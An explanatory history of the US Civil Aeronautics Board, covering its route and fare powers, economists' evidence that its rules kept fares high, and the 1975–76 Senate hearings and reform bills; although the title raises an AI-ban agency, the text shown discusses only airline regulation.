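# How the US Civil Aeronautics Board helped bring about its own abolition, and whether a body enforcing an AI ban could do the same

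## What was the Civil Aeronautics Board, and what did it control?

The Civil Aeronautics Board was an independent US federal agency that decided which airlines could fly between American cities, on which routes and at what fares. Its powers came from the *Civil Aeronautics Act* of 1938. Between 1975 and 1978, the Board's own leaders came to support ending most of this control. Congress removed most of the Board's powers in the *Airline Deregulation Act* of 1978 and closed it on 1 January 1985.

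This control over who may fly where, and at what price, is called economic regulation. Safety regulation is separate and covers the condition of aircraft, pilot training and air traffic management.

### Why the airlines asked for regulation

American airlines in the 1930s were growing fast and losing money. Several crashes had killed prominent people and damaged flying's reputation. The largest airlines ran what little air traffic control existed, and other operators treated it as voluntary. Starting an airline was fairly easy, so established companies faced a steady threat from newcomers.

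The scheduled airlines had belonged to the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, which aircraft manufacturers dominated. Time's *Transport* column reported that all the scheduled airlines walked out to form the Air Transport Association under Colonel Edgar Gorrell, an army flyer in the First World War. One of the association's first activities was lobbying for federal regulation. In *Contrived Competition* (1990), a business history of airline regulation, Vietor cites Gorrell's December 1937 address "Rationalization of Air Transport" as one of the sources for the industry's case.

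Levine (1976), in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, wrote that Congress passed the law largely at the industry's behest, to protect existing carriers from new entrants. Airlines had tried since 1930 to make the business profitable for every firm in it and had failed. The Depression had made politicians receptive to limits on competition, and the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, which regulated road transport, offered a model. Levine openly advocated deregulation, and his account leaves out the crashes, which were a real reason to want a federal authority. His explanation of the economic half of the law is persuasive because its terms were so generous to existing airlines.

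### What Congress created in 1938

President Franklin Roosevelt's administration preferred a single agency for all transport, according to Vietor. Congress instead set up a separate Civil Aeronautics Authority of five members, alongside an Administrator to develop airways and a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. The three had overlapping duties and quarrelled. A reorganisation in 1940 merged the Air Safety Board into the Authority, renamed the combined body the Civil Aeronautics Board, and left air traffic control and most day-to-day safety work to a Civil Aeronautics Administration in the Commerce Department.

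The president appointed the board's five members for six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could come from one party. He could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but he chose the chairman each year. Members could not own airline stock.

In its declaration of policy, Congress told the board's members to promote aviation as well as regulate it. They were to "foster sound economic conditions" in air transport, secure adequate service at reasonable charges, and prevent "unfair or destructive competitive practices". They were to allow competition only "to the extent necessary" for the sound development of a system that met the needs of commerce, the mail and national defence, and Congress left them to judge how much competition that required.

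### The powers, one by one

The Board's most important power was its control over entry. No airline could carry passengers between states without a certificate, the Board's permission to fly named routes. An applicant had to show that it was "fit, willing, and able" and that the "public convenience and necessity" required the service. The second test was harder because a competent airline with money and aircraft could still fail it if the Board's members thought existing service was sufficient. Any interested party, including a rival, could file a protest, and a public hearing followed.

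Each certificate listed the cities at the ends of a route and the stops between them. The Board could also attach conditions, such as letting an airline fly from A to B to C but never non-stop from A to C. An established airline therefore needed permission for every new route. Continental Airlines asked in the late 1960s to fly between Denver and San Diego and went to court after eight years without approval, according to Navasarkian's *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*, a history for the Law Library of Congress.

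A grandfather clause, an exemption for incumbents, made it much easier for airlines already flying in 1938 to get a certificate. A company that applied within 120 days only had to prove that it had operated continuously since 14 May of that year. The law then entitled it to a certificate for its existing routes, unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient.

Airlines also needed the Board's permission to abandon a certificated route, which the Board could grant only after holding a hearing and finding that the abandonment was in the public interest.

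Control over fares worked through published price lists called tariffs. Every airline had to file its fares with the Board and give thirty days' notice of a change, and it could charge neither more nor less than the filed price. A secret discount was as illegal as an overcharge. The Board could suspend a proposed fare for up to 180 days while it investigated. After a hearing it could strike the fare down and set the lawful one itself, or fix a maximum, a minimum or both. The U.S. Congress listed what the members had to weigh in doing so: among other things the effect on traffic, the public's need for service at the lowest cost, and each airline's need for enough revenue to provide adequate service under efficient management. In practice, as GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977) reported, airlines that competed on a route generally charged essentially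 the same fare. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, is the audit agency of Congress.)

Airlines needed the Board's approval by law to merge with one another or with a railway, bus company or aircraft manufacturer. The Board had to refuse a merger that would create a monopoly and so restrain competition or endanger another airline. It had similar authority over directors who sat on the boards of two companies in the business.

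Airlines also had to file every agreement they made with one another, including agreements to pool earnings, fix schedules or limit "wasteful competition". The Board had to approve any agreement that it did not find contrary to the public interest or to the Act. Approval of an agreement or a merger exempted the parties from the antitrust laws as far as they needed to carry out what the Board had allowed. Airlines could therefore lawfully make agreements that would have exposed firms in most other industries to prosecution.

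The Board subsidized airlines through the rates it set for carrying mail. The Post Office paid these rates, which could differ from one airline to another. In setting them, the Board had to consider how much money each airline needed, beyond its other revenue, to keep developing air transport under "honest, economical, and efficient management". An airline with weak passenger income could therefore receive more than carrying the mail was worth. A dozen airlines still received subsidies in 1978.

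The Board could also exempt an airline or a class of airlines from any of these economic rules, except certain labour protections. To do so, it had to find that enforcement would be an undue burden because the airline or class's operations were small or unusual, and that enforcement was not in the public interest.

### What the Board could not control

Congress barred the Board from using certificate conditions to restrict an airline's right to add to or change its "schedules, equipment, accommodations, and facilities". Each airline decided for itself how many flights to run above a basic minimum, which aircraft to buy, how far apart to put the seats and what to serve on board.

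The text of the 1938 Act did not allow the Board to specify flight frequencies, though some later accounts, including Navasarkian's, say that it did. The confusion may arise because, as GAO explained, a certificate required a minimum level of service on each route. The Board could enforce that minimum but had no power to impose a maximum.

Because of this gap, airlines that could not undercut each other on price competed by offering frequent flights and roomy cabins, and Levine reckoned that this left many seats empty. The load factor, the share of seats filled by paying passengers, was about 50 to 55 per cent on the main domestic airlines for most of the decade before 1976.

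### The classes of airline, and who escaped

The trunk carriers were the top class of airlines, the large companies that held the main routes. The class originally consisted of sixteen companies with grandfather certificates, including American, Delta, Eastern, TWA and United. Mergers had reduced it to ten by the mid-1970s. GAO counted eleven in 1974 because it included Pan American, which most lists omit and which had no domestic routes in 1938. On GAO's figures, the trunk carriers flew nearly 90 per cent of domestic passenger traffic between 1969 and 1974. Their domestic business grew from 430 million passenger-miles (one passenger-mile is one paying passenger carried one mile) in 1939 to 121 billion in 1974.

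The Board certificated local service carriers in the years after the Second World War to bring flights to small cities, and eight remained in 1974. At first it was careful to keep them off the trunk carriers' routes, but it later let them onto some, largely because better routes reduced their need for subsidy.

A third group flew charters and occasional services. The Board at first exempted these "irregular" or non-scheduled airlines from the need for a certificate, then spent years arguing with them over how regular their flights could be. Moore and Hahn wrote in *Regulation of Irregular Air Carriers* that the industry had grown far beyond the ideas of 1938 while the statute had barely changed. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Limited Air Carrier Certificates* (1961) records hearings on three bills to give these companies, by then called supplemental carriers, limited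 certificates. The Board had issued the first of these certificates by 1962.

Two kinds of airline operated almost entirely outside the Board's control. The first was air taxis and commuter airlines, which the Board chose to exempt. From 1952 it exempted any operator of aircraft weighing 12,500 pounds or less at take-off, and in 1972 it raised the limit to aircraft with thirty seats. The second was intrastate airlines, over which the Board had no authority because the Act applied to carriage between states. A company fell outside the Act if it kept its flights within one state and avoided passengers connecting to or from other states. A flight between two places in the same state still counted as interstate if it passed through the air over anywhere outside that state, so flights between the islands of Hawaii were covered. California was large enough for Pacific Southwest Airlines and Air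 California to operate within it, and Texas for Southwest Airlines. These airlines flew the same or similar large aircraft as the airlines the Board regulated, and often charged less.

The Board certificated no new trunk carrier between 1938 and the mid-1970s. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, 79 airlines had applied since 1950. This is partly a matter of definition, since "trunk carrier" came to mean a company with a grandfather certificate, and the Board did admit new airlines to the lesser classes. But until shortly before deregulation it authorised none of them to compete with the trunk carriers on equal terms. Existing airlines won some rights on each other's routes, although Levine found that all but a handful of markets had no more than two or three potential competitors.

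### Safety: a separate agency

The 1938 Act dealt with economic and safety regulation in separate chapters, and the Board kept the power to write safety rules after the reorganisation of 1940. The *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* took that power away, kept the Board as an economic regulator, and created the Federal Aviation Agency to handle safety and the use of airspace. The new agency joined the Department of Transportation in 1967 and became the Federal Aviation Administration. Accident investigation, the Board's last safety duty, went to the new National Transportation Safety Board.

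The campaign of the 1970s therefore concerned only routes and prices. None of the reform proposals Levine examined in 1976 would have changed safety rules, and the 1978 law left those rules in place. According to GAO, the Air Transport Association and the Department of Transportation agreed that safety was not an argument for or against economic regulation. Studies had found no correlation between airlines' profits and their fatality rates.

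### Capture, sunset clauses and the instinct to survive

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the industry it regulates more than the public. It can happen without bribery. An airline with millions of dollars at stake in a route case will send lawyers and economists to the hearing, while a passenger who might save a few dollars a year will not attend. Officials who hear mainly from the companies, and rely on them for data, can come to judge their own success by how well the companies are doing. The law encouraged this at the Board by requiring members to consider each airline's need for revenue.

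Capture is one reason to expect an agency to defend its powers, because the groups that benefit from those powers want it to. According to Levine, the beneficiaries of airline regulation included the less efficient airlines, aircraft makers, lenders, some airports, and unionised staff, especially pilots. Few firms in aviation or finance supported even the partial reform then before Congress. An agency's staff also have jobs, expertise and prospects tied to the rules they administer, and after years of deciding which airlines may fly which routes, they tend to believe that somebody must make those decisions. Its heads would lose budget and standing if the agency lost its powers.

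Delay also favours the agency, because a permanent body continues for as long as the legislature does nothing. A sunset clause reverses this by ending a law, power or agency on a set date unless its defenders can get the legislature to keep it. Congress included a sunset clause for the Board in the Airline Deregulation Act.

### Chronology, 1938–1985

- 23 June 1938: The Civil Aeronautics Act becomes law and creates the Civil Aeronautics Authority.
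- 1939–1941: The Authority and its successor decide the grandfather applications of existing airlines.
- 1940: A reorganisation turns the five-member Authority into the Civil Aeronautics Board.
- 1952: The Board exempts operators of small aircraft from most economic regulation.
- 23 August 1958: The Federal Aviation Act becomes law. Safety rule-making leaves the Board.
- 1966: Congress creates the Department of Transportation and the National Transportation Safety Board.
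- 6 February to 21 March 1975: A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy holds the hearings printed in the first volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of Civil Aeronautics Board practices and procedures* (1975).
- 1975: President Gerald Ford appoints John Robson chairman of the Board.
- 6 October 1975: A memorandum, the White House's *Airline Regulatory Reform* (1975), asks senior officials to clear a draft reform bill.
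- April 1976: The Board, under Robson, declares its support for deregulation.
- 1977: President Jimmy Carter appoints the economist Alfred Kahn chairman. Congress deregulates air cargo.
- 19 April 1978: The Senate passes its airline deregulation bill.
- 24 October 1978: Carter signs the Airline Deregulation Act.
- 31 December 1984: The Board ceases operations.
- 1 January 1985: The Board's abolition takes effect. Most of its remaining duties pass to the Department of Transportation and a few to the Postal Service.

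## What evidence showed that the Board's rules kept fares high?

The intrastate airlines of California and Texas charged roughly half as much as Board-regulated airlines did over similar distances. Levine documented the gap in 1965. Over the next decade, other economists measured it on more routes, explained why higher fares had not made the regulated airlines rich, and tested the industry's explanations for the gap.

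### Did airlines need protection from competition?

The Board's control over entry rested partly on a comparison with railways. Two railways between the same towns need two sets of track, so competition duplicates an expensive asset. Bailey, who served on the Board under Kahn, later called the comparison misplaced in her history *Air Transportation Deregulation*. In air travel, governments control the fixed facilities (airports and airspace), and an airline can move its aircraft to another route.

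The economist Richard Caves examined a related argument in 1962. If large airlines had much lower unit costs than small ones, open competition would leave one or two survivors, who could then charge what they liked. Caves found that whole airlines had no such economies of scale, so this argument did not justify federal control of entry. In his 1976 lecture *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, Levine added that the medium-sized airlines Continental and Braniff had lower costs than American and TWA.

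Caves also measured how little competition the Board had allowed. Borenstein and Rose (2013), in *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?*, cite his figures for the hundred largest city pairs in 1958. One airline carried at least 90 per cent of the traffic on 23 of them, and two airlines together carried that share on another 57.

All this weakened the case for restricting entry, but economists could not tell from it what fares would have been without the restrictions. They needed to look at airlines outside the Board's control.

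### The intrastate airlines

Levine's 1965 article compared two busy routes on opposite coasts. The lowest fare between Boston and Washington, where only trunk carriers flew, was $24.65. Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA), an intrastate airline, charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco in the same kind of turboprop aircraft and $13.50 by jet, for a trip 59 miles shorter. Levine thought the low fares were a major reason Los Angeles to San Francisco had become the largest air market in the world. According to Bailey, traffic there grew much faster after the intrastate airlines entered than it did on similar regulated routes.

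By 1976, passengers could pay very different fares on the same route. Levine told his audience that a Californian paid $22.50 to fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while the Board's fare was $44 for someone flying the route as part of an interstate journey. The regulated fare from Dallas to San Antonio was $37, while Southwest charged $25 during the business day and $15 at night and on weekends.

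William Jordan's book *Airline Regulation in America* (1970) compared California routes with interstate routes in the north-east. According to *Trends* (1973), a column in the libertarian magazine Reason, Jordan concluded that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 per cent lower without the Board. His *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (1975) estimated that regulated fares were as much as 50 to 100 per cent too high. The two estimates are close, because a fare that should be 47 per cent lower is about 89 per cent too high.

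Jordan also examined how the intrastate airlines could operate with such low fares. They flew their aircraft for about as many hours a day as the trunk carriers did, but usually fitted 5 to 10 per cent more seats into the same type of aircraft, even when both airlines offered only coach class. They also filled a larger share of their seats, with a load factor that averaged 71.2 per cent from 1954 to 1965, against 59.1 per cent in the trunk carriers' coach cabins. Until the early 1960s they mostly bought older, second-hand aircraft.

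Their staff were also more productive. In 1965 PSA flew 1.27 million seat-miles per employee, compared with 603,000 for the trunk carriers. Part of the difference arose because the trunk carriers handled more cargo, ran city ticket offices and offered first class. Jordan attributed much of PSA's higher productivity to its simpler operations. PSA served no more than five airports before 1965 and generally flew one type of aircraft, whereas in 1972 United served 89 cities with 388 aircraft of several types.

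California was not a perfectly free market. *An Evaluation of Intrastate Airline Regulation in California* (La Mond, 1976) describes the years from 1949 to 1965 as essentially unregulated, but notes that the state's Public Utilities Commission already had power over intrastate fares. In September 1965 the commission also gained control over entry, routes and service. California therefore allows a comparison between heavy and light regulation, which is clearest before late 1965. The state's main routes were also short and unusually busy, so their fares could not by themselves establish what a flight across the continent ought to cost.

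Some evidence came from longer routes. Levine reported that fares between New York and San Juan, Puerto Rico, immediately fell by half after the Board gave Trans-Caribbean Airways a permanent licence in 1956. World Airways, a charter company, applied in 1966 to fly across the country for $79. The Board let that application lapse without a hearing, and World later applied again at $89, when the regular fare was $174. Levine, who was a lawyer at the Board around the time of the first application, had calculated with an airline economist that World would earn 30 to 40 per cent on its investment with two-thirds to three-quarters of its seats full.

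### Why high fares produced half-empty planes

Jordan pointed out that the regulated airlines' profits were high in the mid-1950s and mid-1960s but low or negative before and after, despite high fares, fast-growing demand and protection from new companies. The money from high fares went into costs, above all the cost of flying empty seats.

*Economic regulation of domestic air transport* (Douglas and Miller, 1974) gave the fullest account of how this happened. Passengers care about the fare, how close a departure is to the time they want, and whether a seat will be available. The Board fixed only the fare, so the airlines competed on the other two by adding flights.

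In a hypothetical example, two airlines on the same route share 600 passengers a day at a fixed fare of $50. A flight costs $3,000 to operate however many people are aboard, and each aircraft has 120 seats, so a flight breaks even with 60 passengers. Each airline starts with three flights a day, carries 100 passengers on each and makes a daily profit of $6,000.

The first airline cannot legally charge less than its rival, so it adds a fourth flight. Travellers tend to first try the airline with the most departures, so its share of passengers is larger than its share of flights. Suppose four flights out of seven bring it 64 per cent of the traffic. Its profit rises to $7,200 and its rival's falls to $1,800. The rival then adds a fourth flight to win its passengers back, which leaves each airline with a profit of $3,000.

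If a fifth flight then brings the first airline 61 per cent of the traffic, its profit rises to $3,300 and its rival loses money until it adds a fifth flight too. The ten flights now carry 60 passengers each, so the planes are half empty and neither airline makes any money. But an airline that cut a flight on its own would do worse.

Suppose the Board then tries to restore profits by raising the fare to $60. A flight now breaks even with 50 passengers, so the airlines add flights until there are twelve, each carrying 50. Economists called this the ratchet effect. Borenstein and Rose wrote that it followed the Board's attempts to raise profits through fares, and that the average share of seats filled dropped below 50 per cent in the early 1970s. If the airlines had been free to set fares, one with empty seats could have sold them cheaply, and its rivals would have had to cut fares or flights.

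The example assumes too strictly that extra flights attract no new travellers, but Douglas and Miller argued that most of the passengers on an added flight came from competitors. Load factors fit their model. Planes were emptier on routes with more competitors and on long routes, where the Board's fares exceeded costs by the widest margin. Bailey explained that jets had made long flights relatively cheaper, but the Board's distance formula had not kept up. An efficient airline would have flown fuller planes on long routes than on short ones, because a wait of two or three hours matters less to someone crossing the country than to someone going from Los Angeles to San Francisco for the morning.

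Passengers value frequent flights and spare seats, so a low load factor is not all waste. Douglas and Miller compared actual load factors with the ones that would best suit travellers, given reasonable estimates of what their time was worth. The actual load factors were too low on all routes except fairly short ones served by a single airline. Levine argued less formally, pointing out that people joined bird-watching societies to qualify for cheap charter flights to Europe and put up with inconvenient airports to use them. He also thought that the published load factors understated how empty the planes were. Airlines commonly put about 250 seats in a DC-10 designed for about 350, so a "half-full" DC-10 carried little more than a third of the people it could hold.

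### From California to the whole country

Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, estimated competitive fares for routes that no intrastate airline flew. In "Airline Regulation and Market Performance" (1972), he started with the trunk carriers' own costs and recalculated them assuming all-coach cabins with seating about as dense as PSA's, a load factor of 60 per cent, efficient aircraft used over the distances they were designed for, and a pre-tax return of 12 per cent on capital. The resulting cost per passenger was his estimate of the competitive fare.

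He applied the model to 30 busy routes. Actual fares were 20 to 95 per cent higher than his estimates, and the excess generally grew with distance. GAO dated these fares to 1969, but Borenstein and Rose, like Reason, dated them to 1968. With 1972 data, the excess was 48 to 84 per cent.

Keeler checked the model against intrastate fares in California, and its estimates came within about 3 per cent of them. The test was useful but not fully independent, since he had taken some of his assumptions from PSA. But he assumed that only 60 per cent of seats would be filled, well below the 72 per cent that PSA averaged in the early 1960s, and this made his estimated fares higher than they might have been.

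GAO repeated the work at the Senate subcommittee's request. Its staff reproduced Keeler's results from his data, then replaced parts of his cost model with the Board's own and extended the estimate to the whole domestic trunk system. Between 1969 and 1974, fares averaged 22 to 52 per cent above the estimated level, with the largest excess in 1969 and the smallest in 1974. At the estimated fares, passengers would have saved $1.4 to $1.8 billion a year, even without counting the extra people who would have flown.

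GAO also varied the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Annual saving to existing passengers, 1969–74 |
|---|---|
| None (60 per cent load factor, denser seating) | $1.4–1.8 billion |
| PSA's 72 per cent load factor | $1.9–2.4 billion |
| Trunk carriers' actual coach load factors | $1.1–1.5 billion |
| Trunk carriers' actual seating | $0.5–1.5 billion |

GAO still found savings after every change, but they fell to $0.5 billion in the weakest year when it used the trunk carriers' actual seating. Much of the saving therefore depended on passengers accepting less room, as GAO said. It added that passengers might also find fewer flights on some routes and have more trouble getting a seat on the flight they wanted.

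### A fare comparison from the 1975 hearings

The 1975 Senate hearings made the coastal comparison easy to follow. Bailey gives the figures, which compare 1974 fares on PSA and American Airlines, both flying the Boeing 727-200.

| | San Francisco–Los Angeles (PSA) | Boston–Washington (regulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | $18.75 | $41.67 |
| Distance | 338 miles | 399 miles |
| Fare per mile | 5.5 cents | 10.4 cents |
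| Seats on a 727-200 | 158 | 121 (American) |
| Load factor | 60 per cent | 55 per cent (American) |
| Passengers per flight | 94.8 | 66.6 |

American's regulated fare was 4.9 cents a mile higher than PSA's. PSA's flight carried 42 per cent more people, mainly because it had more seats and partly because it filled a larger share of them. If American had carried 94.8 passengers instead of 66.6, it could have collected the same revenue at 7.3 cents a mile. The extra passengers therefore account for 3.1 cents of the gap, or 64 per cent, and leave 1.8 cents unexplained. With those passengers, the Boston–Washington fare would have dropped from $41.67 to about $29.25, still some $7 above the $22.13 that PSA's rate per mile would give.

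The share of the gap that passenger numbers explain depends on which airline the calculation starts from. If PSA had carried American's 66.6 passengers per flight, it would have needed 7.9 cents a mile to collect its usual revenue, which accounts for only 48 per cent of the gap. Passenger numbers probably explain between half and two-thirds. This estimate is approximate because the load factors are averages for each airline's aircraft and extra passengers cost a little to carry. PSA's higher output per employee, which Jordan had measured, probably explains part of the rest.

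The subcommittee checked the airlines' other explanations. One was that bad weather made flying in the north-east more expensive, but Federal Aviation Administration data showed no additional cost from weather. Another was that California's routes were busier and so cheaper to serve, but the two routes had similar traffic, with about 915,000 passengers in the west and 981,000 in the east. Jordan had dealt with traffic density by comparing how intrastate airlines and trunk carriers scheduled flights on the same three main California routes. The intrastate airlines had fuller planes there too, because they matched their timetables more closely to demand.

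The subcommittee also asked the Air Transport Association to do its own study of what caused the fare differences. The association could explain only about $6 of the difference, which was $20 to $30 on most routes.

Critics of regulation usually have to argue from theory about what an industry would do without it, but the Board's critics could point to airlines that already operated profitably outside its rules, with aircraft that the regulated airlines also flew. The government published financial and traffic data for each regulated airline, often route by route, and the *Official Airline Guide* listed fares and timetables. Anyone could therefore redo the economists' calculations, as GAO did with Keeler's.

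### Would small towns lose their flights?

The industry's most effective objection concerned service rather than fares. Airlines said that profits on busy long routes paid for flights to small places, and that those flights would disappear if competition removed the profits. The evidence from California could not rebut this because it came from crowded routes, and the objection mattered to members of Congress who represented small towns.

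In April 1975 the Air Transport Association listed 1,198 of the 3,087 non-stop routes that the trunk and local service carriers had flown in 1973, or 39 per cent, as at risk of abandonment. The total included 826 subsidised local routes, on the assumption that subsidies would end. The other 372 were trunk routes that a computer simulation had classed as unprofitable. The simulation began with no flights and repeatedly added the most profitable one available until no profitable flight remained. The association warned that keeping trunk service at its 1973 level could require $1 billion in subsidies.

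GAO's *Comments On The Study* (1977) found both parts of the total unreliable. The association had no evidence that subsidies would end, and Board officials said subsidies would continue wherever small-town service was in the public interest. The simulation wrongly required each pair of cities to pay for itself. Real flights often make several stops, and passengers from one leg help fill the next. The simulation had classed Baltimore to Washington as unprofitable, yet in May 1975 five airlines operated 26 flights a day between the two cities. Of the 72,717 passengers who flew between them that year, 55 per cent continued past them on the same aircraft.

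GAO then looked up the 372 trunk routes in the airline guide. Airlines were still flying 352 of them, and at least two companies competed on 198 of those. More important, airlines could already drop all but two of the 352 without the Board's approval if they were losing money on them. The exceptions were Pan American's service to Philadelphia and United's to Bakersfield, California. Airlines had this freedom because a certificate typically required one or two flights a day to each city but did not specify where those flights had to come from. An airline certificated to serve 13 cities could choose among 78 possible pairs.

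The association replied that it had never said every listed route would close. It said the subcommittee had asked at short notice for a list of unprofitable routes, and it had supplied one. It also cited United's analysis of 310 city pairs the airline had served in 1974. United found that 147 did not cover their full costs, but it expected to keep 79 of those for reasons such as the connecting passengers they supplied. That left 68, about a fifth of the 310, in doubt. GAO did not evaluate United's analysis and questioned whether one airline could represent the industry. The Board and the Department of Transportation agreed with GAO that the association's study was unreliable.

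The airlines' past behaviour was a better guide than simulations or company forecasts. According to Levine, the Board had let trunk carriers drop almost any city they wanted since about the mid-1960s. They dropped some at first, as American did with Joplin, Missouri, but very few after that. When the Board suggested taking United off its routes in Oregon's Willamette Valley and California's Central Valley, United fought to stay. Most small towns already relied on commuter airlines such as Air Midwest, which flew from Wichita to Hutchinson, Kansas, without a subsidy or any profitable long routes to support it.

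This evidence suggested that high fares on busy routes were paying for few of the flights to small towns, and that the government could support the rest directly, though it did not guarantee that every town would keep its flights. The Board had subsidised small-city service since a 1944 decision that it called an "experiment". The economist Eads proposed that airlines instead bid for the right to provide a stated amount of service. He expected this to give towns better flights at much lower cost, but warned of pitfalls that could keep the scheme from working.

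## How did airline reform win support in Congress and the White House?

Economists had most of their evidence against the Board's rules by 1974, but the law looked unlikely to change. David Henderson, an economist who worked for the president's Council of Economic Advisers in the summer of 1973, recalled on Econlib that the council's chairman, Herbert Stein, asked him whether to drop airline deregulation because it had so little chance. Henderson said no, and Stein kept it going. A year later the issue reached Congress through a small Senate subcommittee that had no jurisdiction over airlines.

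### Why a Judiciary subcommittee took up airlines

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts chaired the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Administrative Practice and Procedure, which dealt with how federal agencies made decisions. He wanted a Harvard professor to give it some direction and invited Stephen Breyer, who taught antitrust and administrative law and later sat on the Supreme Court. In the Miller Center's *Interview with Stephen Breyer* (2009), Breyer described a dinner at Kennedy's house where they discussed five or six possible projects, including the airlines' illegal campaign contributions and a set of dull but uncontroversial procedural reforms. Henderson, in a later essay for the Hoover Institution, described a choice between only two subjects, airline regulation and procedural changes suggested by Watergate.

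Breyer favoured airlines as the target for reform. People admired the Board for its careful procedures, but he thought it absurd to take such care over decisions that raised prices. Deregulating trucking would have saved consumers more, but the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, would have fought it. Airlines were easier and more glamorous. Breyer also remembered Kennedy saying that Governor Jimmy Carter's speeches about too much government were getting a very good response. Airline reform would let a liberal Democrat offer both less government and lower prices, though Breyer stressed that he was guessing at Kennedy's motives.

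The Commerce Committee had jurisdiction over airlines, and Howard Cannon of Nevada chaired its aviation subcommittee. Kennedy could therefore claim to examine only the Board's procedures, and Cannon objected even to that. Kennedy's aide Thomas Susman recalls in *Persuade, Don't Trade* (2011) that Kennedy handed Breyer a letter from Cannon. In Susman's paraphrase, Cannon wrote that Kennedy had no jurisdiction, that the idea was horrible, and that looking into charter flights would put Pan American out of business.

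The charter hearing, in the autumn of 1974, was a trial run. Breyer and Susman had talked their way into a meeting where the transportation secretary, Claude Brinegar, was urging airlines to keep transatlantic fares up. Brinegar had come straight from a White House meeting on inflation. The airlines were mainly worried about Freddie Laker, a British operator who wanted to fly passengers across the Atlantic for less than $100. A department official warned Breyer that a hearing might bankrupt Pan American. When Kennedy asked whether it would, Breyer said no, but that they would get the blame. Kennedy told him to go ahead, and Laker testified at the hearing that the government's problem was "PanAmania".

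Kennedy needed Cannon, who also chaired the Rules Committee, to approve money for a larger investigation. Cannon approved it, but Breyer guessed that he had never read the memorandum describing the project and thought Kennedy wanted to hire a political aide. Once Cannon had approved the money, he could not easily object to the hearings.

### The hearings of 1975

President Ford's administration was working on its own reform bill and wanted a friendly place to present it. John Barnum, the acting transportation secretary, was the first executive-branch witness. In FindLaw's *What Prompted Airline Deregulation 20 Years Ago* (1998), he recalled considerable debate at the White House over whether to use Kennedy's subcommittee, because Cannon was an old friend of Ford's and would resent the choice. Ford gave permission. The night before the hearing, Barnum and Breyer wrote both Kennedy's questions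 and Barnum's answers. When Kennedy started to quibble with one answer, Breyer poked him in the ribs and whispered that it was the right one.

Breyer wanted the first day of hearings to show that a Republican administration, a Democratic senator, economists and consumer groups agreed, and that the airlines were almost alone in defending the system. The economist Roger Noll told the subcommittee that he knew of no major scholarly work in ten years that found an industry better off with regulation. Complaints about frozen dogs and stranded wheelchair passengers would have made headlines, but Breyer confined them to a single day to leave time to examine how the Board set fares and awarded routes. Kennedy learned rate-setting well enough to catch witnesses out. He wrote in *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation* (1976) that the subcommittee heard 72 witnesses over ten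 days and sent long questionnaires to the Board and every airline.

For most of five years the Board had refused to consider major route applications, without announcing this policy. When Kennedy asked Richard O'Melia, then head of the Board, what the moratorium was for, O'Melia replied that it was over. Breyer dated the start of deregulation to that answer.

The New York Times covered the opening day on page 61, according to the press references in Schiller's *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* (2020), though Breyer remembered the story making the front page. The front-page story came on 30 June, when the paper reported on a draft of the subcommittee's findings. Schiller thinks Breyer almost certainly leaked the draft.

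Breyer told the Miller Center that he had never imagined the hearings would lead to deregulation. He had hoped only to make the Board listen to the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers. By early 1976, when the subcommittee published his 300-page report, the subcommittee was arguing for deregulation outright. Simon Lazarus, a law-school friend of Breyer's on Carter's campaign staff, used the report to interest Carter, who gave a speech on the subject. The report mattered partly because it was ready when Carter's campaign needed an example.

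### Did Ford propose to abolish the Board?

Ford sent Congress his Aviation Act of 1975 on 8 October that year. It was one of three bills to loosen transport regulation; the others covered railways and trucking. In a memorandum in the White House's *Airline Regulatory Reform Legislation* (1975), Paul O'Neill of the federal budget office expected the public to notice the aviation bill most because it affected the price of a service people bought directly. Two senators introduced it "by request", meaning on the administration's behalf, without necessarily endorsing it.

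Ford's bill would have kept the Board, although some later accounts say that he proposed to abolish it. The bill gave the Board new duties that would have continued indefinitely. On 1 January 1981, for example, the Board was to reissue every certificate as a plain list of city pairs, and each year after that it was to publish the traffic figures that determined how far each airline could expand.

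The bill did reduce the Board's discretion considerably:

- The Board would have had ten months to decide most domestic route applications and twelve for major ones. If it missed the deadline, the applicant would get the route automatically.
- It could no longer reject a fare as too low if the fare covered the direct cost of the flight, which excluded overheads, depreciation and interest.
- It would have to admit any fit, willing and able airline to a route that had no certificated non-stop service.
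- It could not approve agreements between airlines to limit flights or share earnings. According to Barnum, agreements to limit flights covered 29 per cent of the three largest airlines' traffic by 1975.

The administration said its bill would not abolish the Board. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Aviation Act of 1975* (1976), a brochure on the bill, officials said the Board would continue to "license carriers, authorize routes, approve fares, and administer the subsidy program". They explained that abrupt change might be disruptive and that the government could propose further cuts after some experience with those in the bill.

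Kennedy did not propose abolition either. *Competition in the Airlines* records a 1977 public debate on reform in which a libertarian asked whether the time had come to close the Board gradually. Kennedy replied that the Senate proposal was probably the strongest with a reasonable chance of success. Albert Casey, the president of American Airlines, complained that the proposal's drafters admitted the Board would need more staff and a bigger budget. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader did call for abolition, according to the Hoover Institution, but the politicians with bills before Congress were asking for less.

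### How Cannon changed his mind

After Kennedy's hearings, if Cannon did nothing, another senator would lead on the subject that had earned Cannon the nickname "Mr. Aviation". Henderson presumes that Cannon did not want to be upstaged. That is plausible, but Cannon also had complaints of his own. He was indignant that the Board had suspended discount fares proposed by United, American and TWA in January 1975, and he had already introduced a bill to relax some of the rules on charter flights.

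The charter rules also gave Cannon a reason to doubt the industry's warnings. In 1974 the president of the Air Transport Association testified that a bill to allow charter tours with only one stop would be "the beginning of the end" of the air transport system. The bill failed, but the Board allowed the tours anyway. When Cannon opened hearings on the Ford bill in April 1976, he observed that United had benefited most from them.

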